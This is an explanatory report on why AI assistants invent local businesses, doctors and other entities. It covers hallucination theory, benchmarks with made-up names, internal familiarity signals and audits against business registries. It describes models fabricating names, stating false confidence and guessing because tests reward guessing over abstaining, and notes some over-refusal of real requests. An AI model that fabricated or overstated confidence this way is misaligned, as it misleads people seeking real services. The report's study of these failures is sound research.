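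The 94% comes from 12 npm requests in which the researchers supplied the fake name, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant will invent a package unprompted. The researchers tested 17 models, five of them from 2023 or 2024, and left out the leading commercial ones. The models were graded on a single written reply, whereas a coding agent that ran the installation command would get an error message if nobody had registered the name.

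Looking up a package in an index does not catch every fabrication. In one of the benchmark's replies, a model recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists, but it does something unrelated. In 18% of the hallucinated replies about nonexistent packages and features, the models attached the fictional name to code that used only real components. The code could run, and searching the index for its components would not reveal the fabrication.

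### No equivalent for local businesses

A fake restaurant has neither an opposing lawyer nor an installation command that fails, and nobody routinely compares an assistant's recommendations with a registry.

The rates from software cannot fill the gap, because they vary too much even among programming languages. In Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, the models went along with 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages but only 33% of those for nonexistent Java features. Charlotin's court database would also be hard to copy for restaurants, because it relies on public decisions that judges were already writing about fake citations, and disappointed diners rarely leave a public record.

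## Theory of why rarely mentioned names are invented

Mathematical work gives a reason to expect AI assistants to invent more dentists and plumbers than hospitals, which are mentioned more often. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions even a model trained on perfectly accurate text will produce falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that are asked questions and can give answers such as "I don't know". They also argued that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

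The proofs concern base models, which have been trained to predict the next word (pretraining) but have not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant (post-training).

### Judging an answer and producing one

Suppose somebody asks which dentist practices at 12 Mill Street in a small town. There is one right name and, say, 1,000 plausible wrong ones. A base model gives each name a probability. Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to build a classifier that labels a name right if its probability is above one in 1,000 (one divided by the number of wrong answers) and wrong otherwise.

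The judge then takes a test in which half of the answers are right and half are wrong ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues proved that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them, in the sense that the model's error rate when it writes answers itself is at least about twice the judge's error rate on this test.

The factor of two arises because right and wrong answers each make up half of the test. It applies separately to each of the two mistakes a judge can make. One mistake is to accept a wrong name, which the judge does only if the model gives that name a probability above one in 1,000. Since 1,000 wrong names share half of the test, each makes up one in 2,000 of it. The model therefore writes the wrong name at least twice as often as the test contains it.

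If the judge rejects the right name, the proof relies on calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The proof needs only a weak version of calibration, in which answers below the judge's cut-off make up about the same share of the model's output as of the kind of text it learned from. So if right answers often fall below the cut-off, the model must often write answers from below it too. Hardly any of those can be right, because the only right name has a probability of at most one in 1,000.

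Pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration because it adjusts a model to improve its predictions. If the model gave the answers above the cut-off too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions.

### Facts with no pattern

A model can tell valid text from errors well when there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can reject "Greatings" even in a sentence it hasn't seen before. But it can't infer who practices at 12 Mill Street from patterns in the rest of the text. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and represent them by assuming that the right answer to each question is drawn at random.

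If the training text never answered the Mill Street question, the draw might as well take place after training. The names that the judge will accept are already fixed by then, so on average it gets half of the test items for that question wrong. Doubling this 50% gives 100%, so when a calibrated base model names a dentist in reply to a question that its training text never answered, the name is almost always wrong. The model's overall error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of such questions, which statisticians call the missing mass.

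Nobody can count the missing mass directly, because it consists of facts absent from the training text. Kalai and Vempala estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Removing a random example from the training text removes its fact entirely only if that fact appeared once. The singleton rate is therefore the share of examples that would have been new to a model trained on all the others, which is a good guide to how often the next example will be new.

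In a set of ten training examples about dentists, six might be about Dr. A, two about Dr. B, one about Dr. C and one about Dr. D. The last two examples are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four dentists appear only once. This gives an estimate that about 20% of further examples would be about a dentist the text has not mentioned.

The unavoidable errors concern dentists who never appeared at all. Dr. C and Dr. D matter because they indicate how many such dentists there are likely to be. An ideal model could reproduce the details of both perfectly, but a real model may lose information that appeared only once, which would add to the errors.

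### The theorem with numbers

The arbitrary-facts theorem puts a lower limit on a base model's errors:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The error rate is the share of questions to which the model gives a false answer.
- sr is the singleton rate, not counting training examples in which the answer is "I don't know".
- E is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question. If questions differ, E is the smallest such number.
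- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- δ (delta) is the miscalibration, meaning the gap between how often answers above the judge's cut-off occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from.

The limit holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random draw of facts and training examples.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples about small-town dentists and similar local professionals, with a singleton rate of 20% and at least 1,000 possible wrong answers to each question. The term 2/E is then 0.2 percentage points, and the term with N is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 1.5 points. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the error rate is at least 18.3%. If δ is three points, the minimum drops to 15.3%.

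The result depends heavily on N, the number of examples. With one million examples, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 8%. With 10,000, the correction is about 90 points, which puts the limit below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't mean that models make fewer mistakes when they have less to learn from.

Kalai and colleagues also showed that the limit can't be much higher. They describe a calibrated model that remembers every answer it has seen and otherwise picks at random. In the case with 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

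Kalai and Vempala use the singleton rate to compare kinds of facts. A post about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday probably appears once. The title of a scientific article usually appears in several places, such as indexes, web pages and the author's CV, so the theory doesn't imply that models must invent titles. Models invent them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many facts. Published court decisions also tend to appear in many places, so the singleton rate probably doesn't explain the fake precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* either.

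A family dentist with one web page and a few directory entries is somewhere in between. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, so several copies of the same directory entry may count as only one example.

### Recommending a plumber

The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, but "recommend a plumber in this town" has several. The link between judging and producing still holds, because its general form allows any number of right answers. That form subtracts a correction of V/E, where V is the largest number of right answers to any question. For a town with 20 plumbers (V) and 10,000 plausible wrong names (E), the correction is only 0.2 percentage points.

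The singleton rate applies less well to recommendations. If a model's training data contains a lot about one plumber in a town, the model can name that plumber every time and be right, however many others the data leaves out. If the data contains nothing about any of them, any name the model produces is a blind guess, with about a 1 in 500 chance of being right. By this reasoning, invented names should be more common in small towns than in large cities, which an audit can check.

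The original proof by Kalai and Vempala fits recommendations better in one respect, because the model writes statements without being asked a question, and any number of them, such as "Dana Reyes is a plumber in Millbrook", can be true. But they assume that the model mentions plumbers about as often as the training text does, whereas someone who asks for the best plumber is presumably steering it toward prominent ones. They also assume that every statement missing from the text is equally likely to be true, but an invented plumber named John Smith is more likely to be real than one named Dana Reyes. Another version of their proof allows these probabilities to differ somewhat, but its guarantee is weaker.

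Assistants also tend to name several businesses at once, and Kalai and colleagues count a reply as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If each name in a list of three had an independent 20% chance of being invented, 49% of such lists would include at least one invented name.

### Tests on small models

Companies rarely release their assistants' training data, so outsiders can't calculate a singleton rate for dentists and compare it with ChatGPT's errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead trained small models on data they controlled.

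The simplest of these models were trained on film records, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They generated new records one entry at a time, choosing each entry based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. The result is still consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too. But a singleton rate of 20% doesn't predict that 20% of names will be invented. The exact numbers varied so much with the model and the data that Miao and Kearns focused on the direction of the effect.

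Miao and Kearns also trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on fictional biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less when the rate was lower. The researchers then deliberately repeated a small part of the training data. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, which are more like today's assistants, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

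Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it draws less often on facts it has barely learned. They warn that the model may also come to favor whatever was repeated. An assistant trained this way might invent fewer dentists but recommend the same few real ones to everyone.

### New statements and search

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, concluded that giving up calibration is not enough to keep a model from hallucinating if it still produces statements that its training text does not contain. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate. Their theory assumes that everything in the training text is true, so every hallucination is an innovation. Nearly every innovation is also a hallucination, because false statements vastly outnumber the true ones missing from the training text, and the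 model cannot tell them apart.

Suppose there are at most one million true statements, and one billion statements, true or false, are missing from the training text. Das and Srivastava's bound then implies, with 99% probability, that at least 90% of the model's new statements are false. If 10% of its output is new, at least 9% of it is hallucinated.

The paper also addresses a gap in Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof. Under the proof's weaker assumptions, the guarantee fades as the training text grows, which might suggest that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala closed the gap by adding an assumption about how often the unseen statements occur. Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption, but to express their result in terms of missing mass, they have to divide the missing mass by the number of true statements plus one. With a million true statements, the guarantee almost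 disappears, so the bound based on the innovation rate is more useful.

For assistants that search the web, Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its search tool as one system, and counting everything the system could retrieve as if it were training text. Search then helps because it gives the system many more real names to repeat. But the system can still write something that no page contains, for instance by putting a real doctor in the wrong town. This may partly explain why 36% of recommended doctors in Ibrahim and Zaki's test remained unmatched with search on. Das and Srivastava make this suggestion in a short appendix without testing it. The suggestion also can't account for planted entities, because it would count a fake clinic on a retrieved page as a fact.

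The main experiment used simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, the experiment counted text as a hallucination if a human or an AI judge did not accept it as a possible review, which is closer to testing for gibberish than for plausible false names.

### A model can decline to answer

All of these results allow for a model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated by the theorem's definition, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in ordinary text.

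Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not be enough to stop the guessing. A calibrated base model would give that answer about as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time. Post-training can change this because its goal is no longer only to predict text. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

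Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the stronger claim that a model free of hallucinations is mathematically impossible. Their proof lists all possible models and then constructs a set of right answers on which each model fails at least once. An "I don't know" counts as a failure unless it is the constructed answer. The proof therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that no model can answer every question correctly. It does not establish how often a model would invent a person, such as a dentist.

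### Why tests reward a guess

Models can abstain, so it is odd that they don't do so more often. Kalai asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues largely blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

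If a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, so guessing is better only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is three points for a threshold of 75%. The table shows the average score for a guess.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
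|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Assistants with search have the same incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting that the search found nothing.

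*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

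They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the researchers scored the models by a rule stated in the question, the models did better with the double check than without it at every penalty for wrong answers. This included a penalty of zero, where the check chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

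The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine which version of a model looks better. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from such tests, and a developer could train a model to abstain before the tests change. Telling the models the scoring rule also wasn't enough to stop them from guessing too often. The questions promised partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. When this credit was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, whereas they would have scored zero by answering "I don't know" every time.

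## Laboratory tests of whether models recognise a name they do not know

A model can abstain at the right times only if its computation distinguishes names it has learned about from names it hasn't. Researchers can test this with made-up names. Any date or location a model gives for an invented festival is false, so researchers don't have to look up the right answer.

### Questions about things that do not exist

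*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 nonexistent names built from pieces of real ones. For events and similar entities, a program separated common patterns from rarer words and recombined them, so that "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" became a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". For technical terms, it swapped or blended words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The 25,510 entities include festivals, elections and train crashes but not local businesses, and the researchers left out people for privacy reasons.

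Recombination can produce a real name by accident. Jung and Gonen therefore searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each of 109,573 candidate names and discarded the 28% that appeared there. They then thinned out overused patterns. They also had a model look up 2,260 of the remaining names on Google, and it flagged 4.6% as real. In a separate check, 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

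Six models answered questions about whether each named thing exists, what it means, when it happened or began, and where. A seventh model checked whether each reply abstained, for example by denying that the thing exists or expressing doubt. Every other reply counted as a hallucination.

The models hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, with rates of 46% and 87%. Without it, they would be about 10% and 23%. Each of the six models hallucinated more often when asked what the thing means than when asked whether it exists.

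Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to the wording, since "What does X mean?" implies that X exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because "When did X happen?" also implies this, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in only 1.4% of its replies to questions about dates, compared with 10% for questions about existence. They also suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than one about a date.

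Someone who asks for the best dentist in a small town likewise assumes that the town has one. Once the assistant gives a name, they might do better to ask it whether the practice exists than to ask for more details. However, the researchers supplied all the names in this test, so the test doesn't show how well a model can check a name it has just produced itself.

The six main models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Commercial assistants generally run on larger models. Jung and Gonen tested other models on part of the collection. The table gives hallucination rates for 1,200 nonexistent entities.

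| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
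| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models in the table did worse than the smaller ones, and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. GPT-OSS, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, rarely affirmed that a nonexistent event was real, but gave a location for one 80% of the time.

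A low rate can also come from general reluctance to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest overall rate of the six main models, also tended to abstain more often on common things that do exist. Abstaining replies can also contain false information, which the researchers found in 11 of the 64 they read. For instance, Qwen 3 8B rightly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a supposed 2017 incident in which a derailment near the Atlanta airport grounded a plane.

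A family dentist's name appears only rarely on the web, so the results for invented names matter for recommendations only if models treat rare and invented names alike. Jung and Gonen compared the invented names with rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.777 with those for rare names and at 0.306 with those for common names. This makes sense if a model has almost as little information about a rare name as about an invented one, which is also the situation the singleton theorem describes.

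Invented names are a convenient way to study when models guess. Researchers can't use them to measure how often guesses about rare real names are false, because a guess about something real, such as a festival, may be right. Two human raters also found the invented entity names less specific than rare real ones, so the imitation is imperfect.

### Invented places among real ones

Wang, Feng and colleagues ran a test closer to local recommendations in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025). They took real places from two open map databases and had a large Llama model invent plausible ones. They removed any invented place that matched a real one in their data and put the rest into multiple-choice questions. One question asks which of the options is a point of interest in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. Picking the cafe counts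 as fabrication. The library is real, so picking "neither" counts as omission, meaning the model failed to recognize a real place.

Fabrication can send a customer to a cafe that doesn't exist, while omission deprives a real cafe of a customer. Wang and colleagues found more omissions than they had expected and concluded that models mostly lack knowledge rather than make things up. But "neither" was the only cautious answer available, so some omissions may have been the closest a model could come to abstaining.

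The 20 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, did poorly. On the Beijing questions about which places exist, the best score was 48%, compared with 41% for random picks. GPT-4o also scored 41%, and the largest Llama model scored 37%. The full test adds questions about how places relate to one another and about attributes such as a restaurant's category. The top score on it was 50%, compared with 36% for random picks.

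Wang and colleagues also report that models hallucinate more about places with less coverage online, but their scores support this only in part. They tested seven models on six cities. The average overall score was 46% for New York, 42% for both Beijing and Sucre, Bolivia, and about 40% for London, Cairo and Kabul. On the questions about which places exist, the models did better in Kabul and Sucre than in Beijing or London, possibly because the invented names for Kabul and Sucre were easier to spot.

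In a second version of the test, the models could also choose "Cannot Determine". Models that often chose it tended to fall in the rankings. Kalai and colleagues criticized this kind of incentive to guess.

The proposed remedy is extra training that builds on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on individual answers labeled as factual or hallucinated. Training adjusts the model to increase the value of each answer. Apart from constant weights, this value is σ(β(r − z)) for a factual answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a hallucinated one.

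- r is the logarithm of the answer's probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the original model.
- z measures how far the model has drifted from the original overall.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- β controls how soon the curve levels off. With a high β, a smaller change is enough, so the model stays closer to the original.

Ordinary KTO uses one β throughout. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for whether places exist, 0.3 for relations between places and 0.5 for attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, these settings raised the overall score on the second version of the test from 35% to 49%, compared with 37% for the best single β. The score for whether places exist rose from 41% to 57%. The Llama model lost about five points on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The gain for a Qwen model was smaller, from 18% to 24%.

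The training examples and test questions came from the same map data, although no example appeared in both, and the same Llama model generated the false places in each. The trained model may therefore have learned more about local places, or about how Llama makes up names, without getting better at noticing when a name is unfamiliar in general.

### Recommendations from a closed catalog

The researchers supplied the names in both tests, whereas in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) the models generated them. Each model received the last 30 items from a person's history and recommended ten more. The test covered about 300 people in each of three catalogs, which contain 62,423 films, 150,346 businesses on Yelp and 890,874 toys on Amazon. The table shows the share of recommendations that were not in the catalog.

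| Model | Films | Yelp businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

These are not quite rates of fabrication, because a real toy or restaurant may be missing from the catalog. Ravikumar suggests that models do well on films because film titles appear all over the web, while the names of obscure toys rarely appear outside shopping pages. The study didn't measure how often the titles appeared in training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

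The models also rated their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Average confidence for each combination of model and catalog stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of recommendations that were in the catalog ranged from 39% to 99.4%. Every model was therefore underconfident about films and 24 to 43 points overconfident about toys.

Ravikumar thinks the confidence score reflects how well the item suits the person, not whether it exists. A model may give a nonexistent puzzle an 80 because a puzzle would be a good choice for that customer. Mistral's confidence also hardly differed for Amazon customers whose actual next item was less popular, although only 28% of its recommendations for them were in the catalog, compared with 52% for other customers.

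In Ravikumar's test, discarding low-confidence recommendations did little to remove invented items. Ravikumar used a separate group of people to find the confidence cutoff that would keep a chosen share, such as 90%, of the recommendations that were in the catalog, then applied that cutoff to the models' other recommendations. Across 48 combinations of model, catalog and cutoff, the out-of-catalog rate fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them it rose. Because real and nonexistent items received similar confidence ratings, the filter removed both in similar proportions.

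Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt tied the task to the catalog, the rate on Yelp fell from 12.9% to 1.5% for Llama and from 14.4% to 8.9% for Claude. But Llama's average confidence rose by about ten points while Claude's fell by 14, so the confidence scores still didn't have a consistent meaning. The new wording also changed which businesses Llama recommended, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had become better at judging its original list.

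### How the matching rule changes the rate

Checking for an exact match between a model's title and a catalog entry rejects real items whenever the model words the title slightly differently. Ravikumar found that this method recovered only about half of the items that a human had confirmed. Researchers often use a looser rule that accepts a match if all the words of one title appear in the other. Under that rule, a hypothetical catalog entry for "Wooden Train" would confirm an invented "Wooden Train Rescue Station Deluxe Set". A stricter rule that takes length into account avoids this mistake but misses the film *Se7en*, which the catalog lists as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

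One person checked 201 recommendations by hand to compare the rules. Under the loose rule, 6.2% of the Amazon toys in this sample were missing from the catalog. The hand check was more accurate and found that 51.1% were missing.

The usual measure of agreement with human labels, F1, can hide this problem. It combines the share of accepted titles that are correct with the share of correct titles that are accepted. A useless rule that accepts every title scored 0.78 out of 1, ahead of exact matching at 0.66. Ravikumar instead compared the share of titles each method accepted with the share the human accepted, because the published rate depends on the share accepted.

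The best method on this criterion used another AI model, which was given eight possible catalog entries for each title and picked the matching one, if any. It made 24 mistakes on the 201 items, but they partly canceled out, so its overall rate was only four percentage points too low. It was wrong about 22% of the toys, and the true out-of-catalog rate for toys could be anywhere from 42% to 61%, according to the study. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between toys and films, but the small differences between models on toys may not be real. Audits that check doctors or shops against official registries depend on the same kind of matching rule.

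### Signals for known and unknown names

A model's internal calculations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones much better than the confidence number it writes when asked does.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested small Gemma 2 models on details about basketball players, movies, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many components, of which only a few are active at once. One component was active almost exclusively for known entities of all four types, and another for unknown ones. The second was also active for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

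When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity component, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Removing that component's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity component made the model supply details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

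Ferrando and colleagues had found these components in the base model, but the components affected refusals in the version trained as an assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a recognition signal that the base model already had. When the unknown-entity component is active, it also causes the parts of the model that normally retrieve details about a name to give that name less weight.

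Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components, active by default, leads the model to say it lacks information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a "known entities" component that switches this response off. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate it, so Claude declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the component artificially, Claude answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

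The same failure can occur naturally if Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model then answers without the facts. In a related case, someone asked Claude for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The summer reading list that credited Isabel Allende with a nonexistent novel looks like the same kind of error.

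An invented clinic with an ordinary name might also seem familiar to a model, because parts of the name occur in the names of many real clinics. Neither study tested this, though Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more about made-up names that resembled real ones. The correlation was only about 0.2. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

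Two studies from July 2026 more clearly separate whether a name is familiar to a model from whether it is real. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four Polish models the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it wrote its answer. This measure distinguished a randomly chosen famous name from a randomly chosen invented one at least 95% of the time, and famous names from obscure real ones at least 96% of the time. A low reading therefore does not mean that a name is invented, and a check based on this measure could flag a real family dentist as readily as a fabricated one.

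The models made almost no use of the signal, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about athletes. Recognizing a famous name didn't guarantee a correct answer. The largest and smallest models both separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the largest was right in all five attempts for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and 1,200 real Polish entities, sorted by Wikipedia page views. In models with extra training on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with popularity. In the other models, the score hardly rose with popularity but still separated real names from invented ones. Every real entity had its own Wikipedia article, so even the least popular were better documented than most local plumbing businesses.

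Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the study that refused on its own. Brzezinka raised its refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and lowered the rate for unknown ones from 73% to zero, by adjusting its familiarity signal at a single layer. The other models also had a familiarity signal, but their training had apparently not taught them to abstain when it was weak.

A developer could read the signal and have the assistant search the web whenever a name in the question seems unfamiliar. Brzezinka found that such a check compared well with other methods that work before the model answers, although methods that examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average. A request for a plumber contains no plumber's name to check, so the software would have to read the signal as the model writes each name. Brzezinka notes that other researchers have used it this way to detect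 invented entities in long answers.

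## Audits of local recommendations against registries of real businesses

In the laboratory tests, researchers supplied the invented names or confined the models to a catalog. People looking for a doctor or a restaurant don't do either, so researchers have also audited assistants with thousands of ordinary requests. Two large audits from 2026 appear to disagree about restaurants. In one, researchers found Google Maps listings for nearly all the restaurants that a commercial model recommended. In the other, researchers could not find about a quarter of the restaurants that the newest models named.

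### Early audits of surgeons

In April 2023, Parikh, Oca and colleagues asked three free chatbots to recommend eyelid surgeons in the 20 largest US cities (*Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, 2024). They looked up all 672 suggestions and rejected 133. Of these, 87 were people in another city and 34 were people who did not exist. The rejection rate was 38.3% for ChatGPT, which then answered without searching the web, 15.7% for Google's Bard, and 4.6% for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which did search the web.

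Some of the names that passed the check may also have been invented. They included the names of two pediatricians and a heart specialist, so a chatbot may have made up a surgeon whose name happened to match that of another local doctor.

Haupt and colleagues (2026) later sent ChatGPT 40,500 requests for orthopedic surgeons in four cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, ChatGPT refused just over half of the requests, and fewer than half of the names that Haupt's team checked belonged to valid surgeons.

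A much smaller test went better for ChatGPT. Gazan, Emrich and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?*, described three complaints, such as a shoulder injury, to three assistants and asked them to recommend doctors in two towns where the researchers knew the doctors. All 17 of ChatGPT's names suited the complaint, compared with 9 of Gemini's 21 and 4 of DeepSeek's 10. DeepSeek invented five doctors. Three of the nine phone numbers ChatGPT gave were wrong. Seventeen names are too few to show that ChatGPT had stopped getting names wrong, because an assistant that gets one name in ten wrong would still have a 17% chance of getting all 17 right.

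### Doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and advisers in 100 cities

In August 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki asked AI assistants to recommend primary care doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They looked up the doctors, nursing homes and hospitals in Medicare's records and the firms in the roster of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers.

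The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model, which answered from memory. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model, with search off and on, using the same 2,010 prompts in both settings. The open model received a larger set of 10,854 prompts, so comparisons with it are less exact. The table shows the share of recommended names that the researchers found in the right city.

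| Provider | Open model | Commercial model, search off | Commercial model, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4% | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 0.06% | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 25.0% to 44.3% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 23% | 44.1% | 51.8% |

The open model's hospital figures are for the smallest third and the largest third of the metropolitan areas. Its figure for advisory firms comes from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model. The 0.06% for nursing homes is 5 names out of 9,081.

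Some of the unmatched names belong to real organizations. Hospitals are large and well documented, yet nearly half of the recommended ones had no match even with search on. Name matching is part of the problem, since the looser rule used for hospitals raised their match rate with search from 35.8% to 52.5%. For advisory firms, the researchers discarded any name that fitted more than one entry, including Morgan Stanley, and many small advisers register with a state instead of the SEC.

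Comparing match rates with and without search gives better evidence, because most gaps in a registry lower both rates. Search raised the match rate by 53 percentage points for doctors and 39 for nursing homes, but only 4 for hospitals and 8 for advisory firms. If most of the doctors named from memory had been real people missing from Medicare's file, search could not have raised the rate so much.

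A match can also be a coincidence, and the doctor questions can be used to estimate how often. They all asked for primary care, and 13.5% of the clinicians in the national file have that specialty. When an invented name matches a local clinician by chance, that clinician should therefore be a primary care doctor about 13.5% of the time. The share should be far higher for genuine recommendations.

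Of the doctors matched to the open model's recommendations, 11.4% practiced primary care, compared with 79.9% for the commercial model with search off and 97.9% with search on. The open model's 4% match rate was therefore coincidental, and the model recommended practically no real local doctors.

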